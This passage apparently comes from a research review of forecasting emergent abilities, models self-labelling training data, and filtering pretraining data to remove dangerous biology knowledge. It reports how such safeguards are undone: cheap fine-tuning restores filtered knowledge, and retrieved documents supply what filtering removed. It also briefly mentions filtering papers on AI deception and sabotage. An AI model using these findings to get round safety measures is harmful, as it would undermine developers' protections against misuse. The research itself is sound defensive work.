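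Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to 20 new runs with a wider network or a different artificial language. In 19 of them, the ability appeared within the 300-step window that the rule had forecast. The rule failed in a language designed to fool it, in which knowing the previous token was useful for reasons besides copying. It gave false alarms in all ten runs that Howe had set up so that copying could never develop. Also requiring an early sign of copying removed the false alarms.

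All these methods can forecast only abilities that someone has thought to test. Ruan and colleagues need test scores, Snell and colleagues need fine-tuning examples with answers, and Howe needs to know which part of the network forms first. Chance also limits the forecasts, since the random seed can determine whether a small model gains a skill at all, as Baherwani and colleagues confirmed.

Forecasts are also less reliable when the training data change. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, but this holds only if the models share the same training data. Snell and colleagues compared two series of models that differed only in their training text. When loss was measured on the same web pages for both, the newer series began to succeed on a knowledge exam at a higher loss. Their method predicted which series would succeed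 first, but only after they fine-tuned small models from each.

### Training a model on its own answers

If pretraining has already taught a model what a correct solution is, further training may not need people to say which solutions are correct. Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization, has the model label its own training examples and looks for a set of labels that fit together:

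score = α · Σ log p(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can guess each label from the others. The second part penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one problem correct. The program

1. gives eight random examples random labels;
2. picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far;
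3. changes labels that now contradict each other;
4. keeps the result if the score rose, and sometimes even if it fell, though less and less often as the search goes on.

When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has chosen.

Suppose a model has to label four claims as true or false: 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 × 3 = 9 and 3 × 3 = 6. The labels true, false, true, false are consistent because they mark correct arithmetic. The labels true, false, false, true are also consistent, because they mark even answers. A model trained on a great deal of human text favors the first set because it treats "true" as much more likely to mean "correct" than "even".

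The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3 models on labels from different sources:

| What the model had to judge | Its own labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Whether a claim is true | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% |
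| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Human annotators got only about 60 percent on the blog posts, so the model's own labels drew out an ability that people could not have taught it by example. The advantage over crowd workers in the third row is less impressive because the human training labels were noisy. Each came from a single worker, whereas each test label was the majority view of four people.

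The test questions may also have been in Llama's pretraining data, which Wen and colleagues could not inspect. In a further experiment, they tested whether the method could help to train a commercial assistant. Overlap is less of a concern there because the data were not in Claude's pretraining data. They used a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on these labels, and used its scores as rewards to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's scoring models graded both assistants.

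The method fails when the model would not arrive at the wanted concept from the question. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. Asked only which poem was better, the model did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem does not favour mentions of the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the pattern in terms of compression. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description for the pretrained model, so the method works when pretraining has given the model a good approximation of the process that produces the true answers. Developers still have to name the concept they want, and Wen and colleagues write that people must check that the model has understood it as intended.

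### Removing text before training

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning something by leaving the text that teaches it out of the pretraining data. They can instead suppress the knowledge after pretraining, but a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back. This weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the training data. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from technical biology texts, which was about 8 percent of the documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let the harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1 percent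 of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question text. In a version where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably.

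The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect the greater obstacle to be finding good text to train on, since the materials for their test had cost others over $200,000 to make.

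Filtering stops working when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. The models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology, so a search tool may give them what the filter removed. Adding a post-training safeguard blocked these answers, though no combination of defenses they tried withstood every attack. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by supplying sensitive documents only to users it trusts.

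### How much does filtering achieve?

Anthropic reported a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about such topics fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, and other abilities did not drop significantly. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, which was small to begin with. Adding a second classifier, which had done better on artificial test documents, slightly raised the score on harmful questions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

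One difficulty is that a model can learn an ability from short passages in documents about something else. GPT-2 learned some basic French from the few French phrases in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed single tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

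The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learns to refuse easily because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

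In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also, once every 50 training steps, changed the weights to make some of those documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers. A model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both numbers are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, probably because a model can lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts needed to answer test questions. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data.

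Filtering training data works less well for protein models than for text models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, as BERT does with words, and left all viral proteins out of the training data. This made the largest network, with 3 billion weights, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but not in others. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the ability with at most about $80 of computing. Developers of biological models have relied on filtering as a safeguard, for example in Evo 2, a model of DNA.

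Filtering may also reduce performance more as models grow. Mohri and Duchi (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large, thoroughly trained models benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. They studied filters for quality, not safety, but their result suggests that any broad filter will somewhat reduce a large model's performance, even if a test on a small model shows no loss.

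O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training. This casts doubt on a proposal by Chen and colleagues to remove papers from the training data that describe how an AI system might deceive or sabotage. Such a filter might keep a model from learning particular techniques but do little to reduce its inclination to use them.

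Developers must also decide in advance what to remove from the pretraining text, and their practice varies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.
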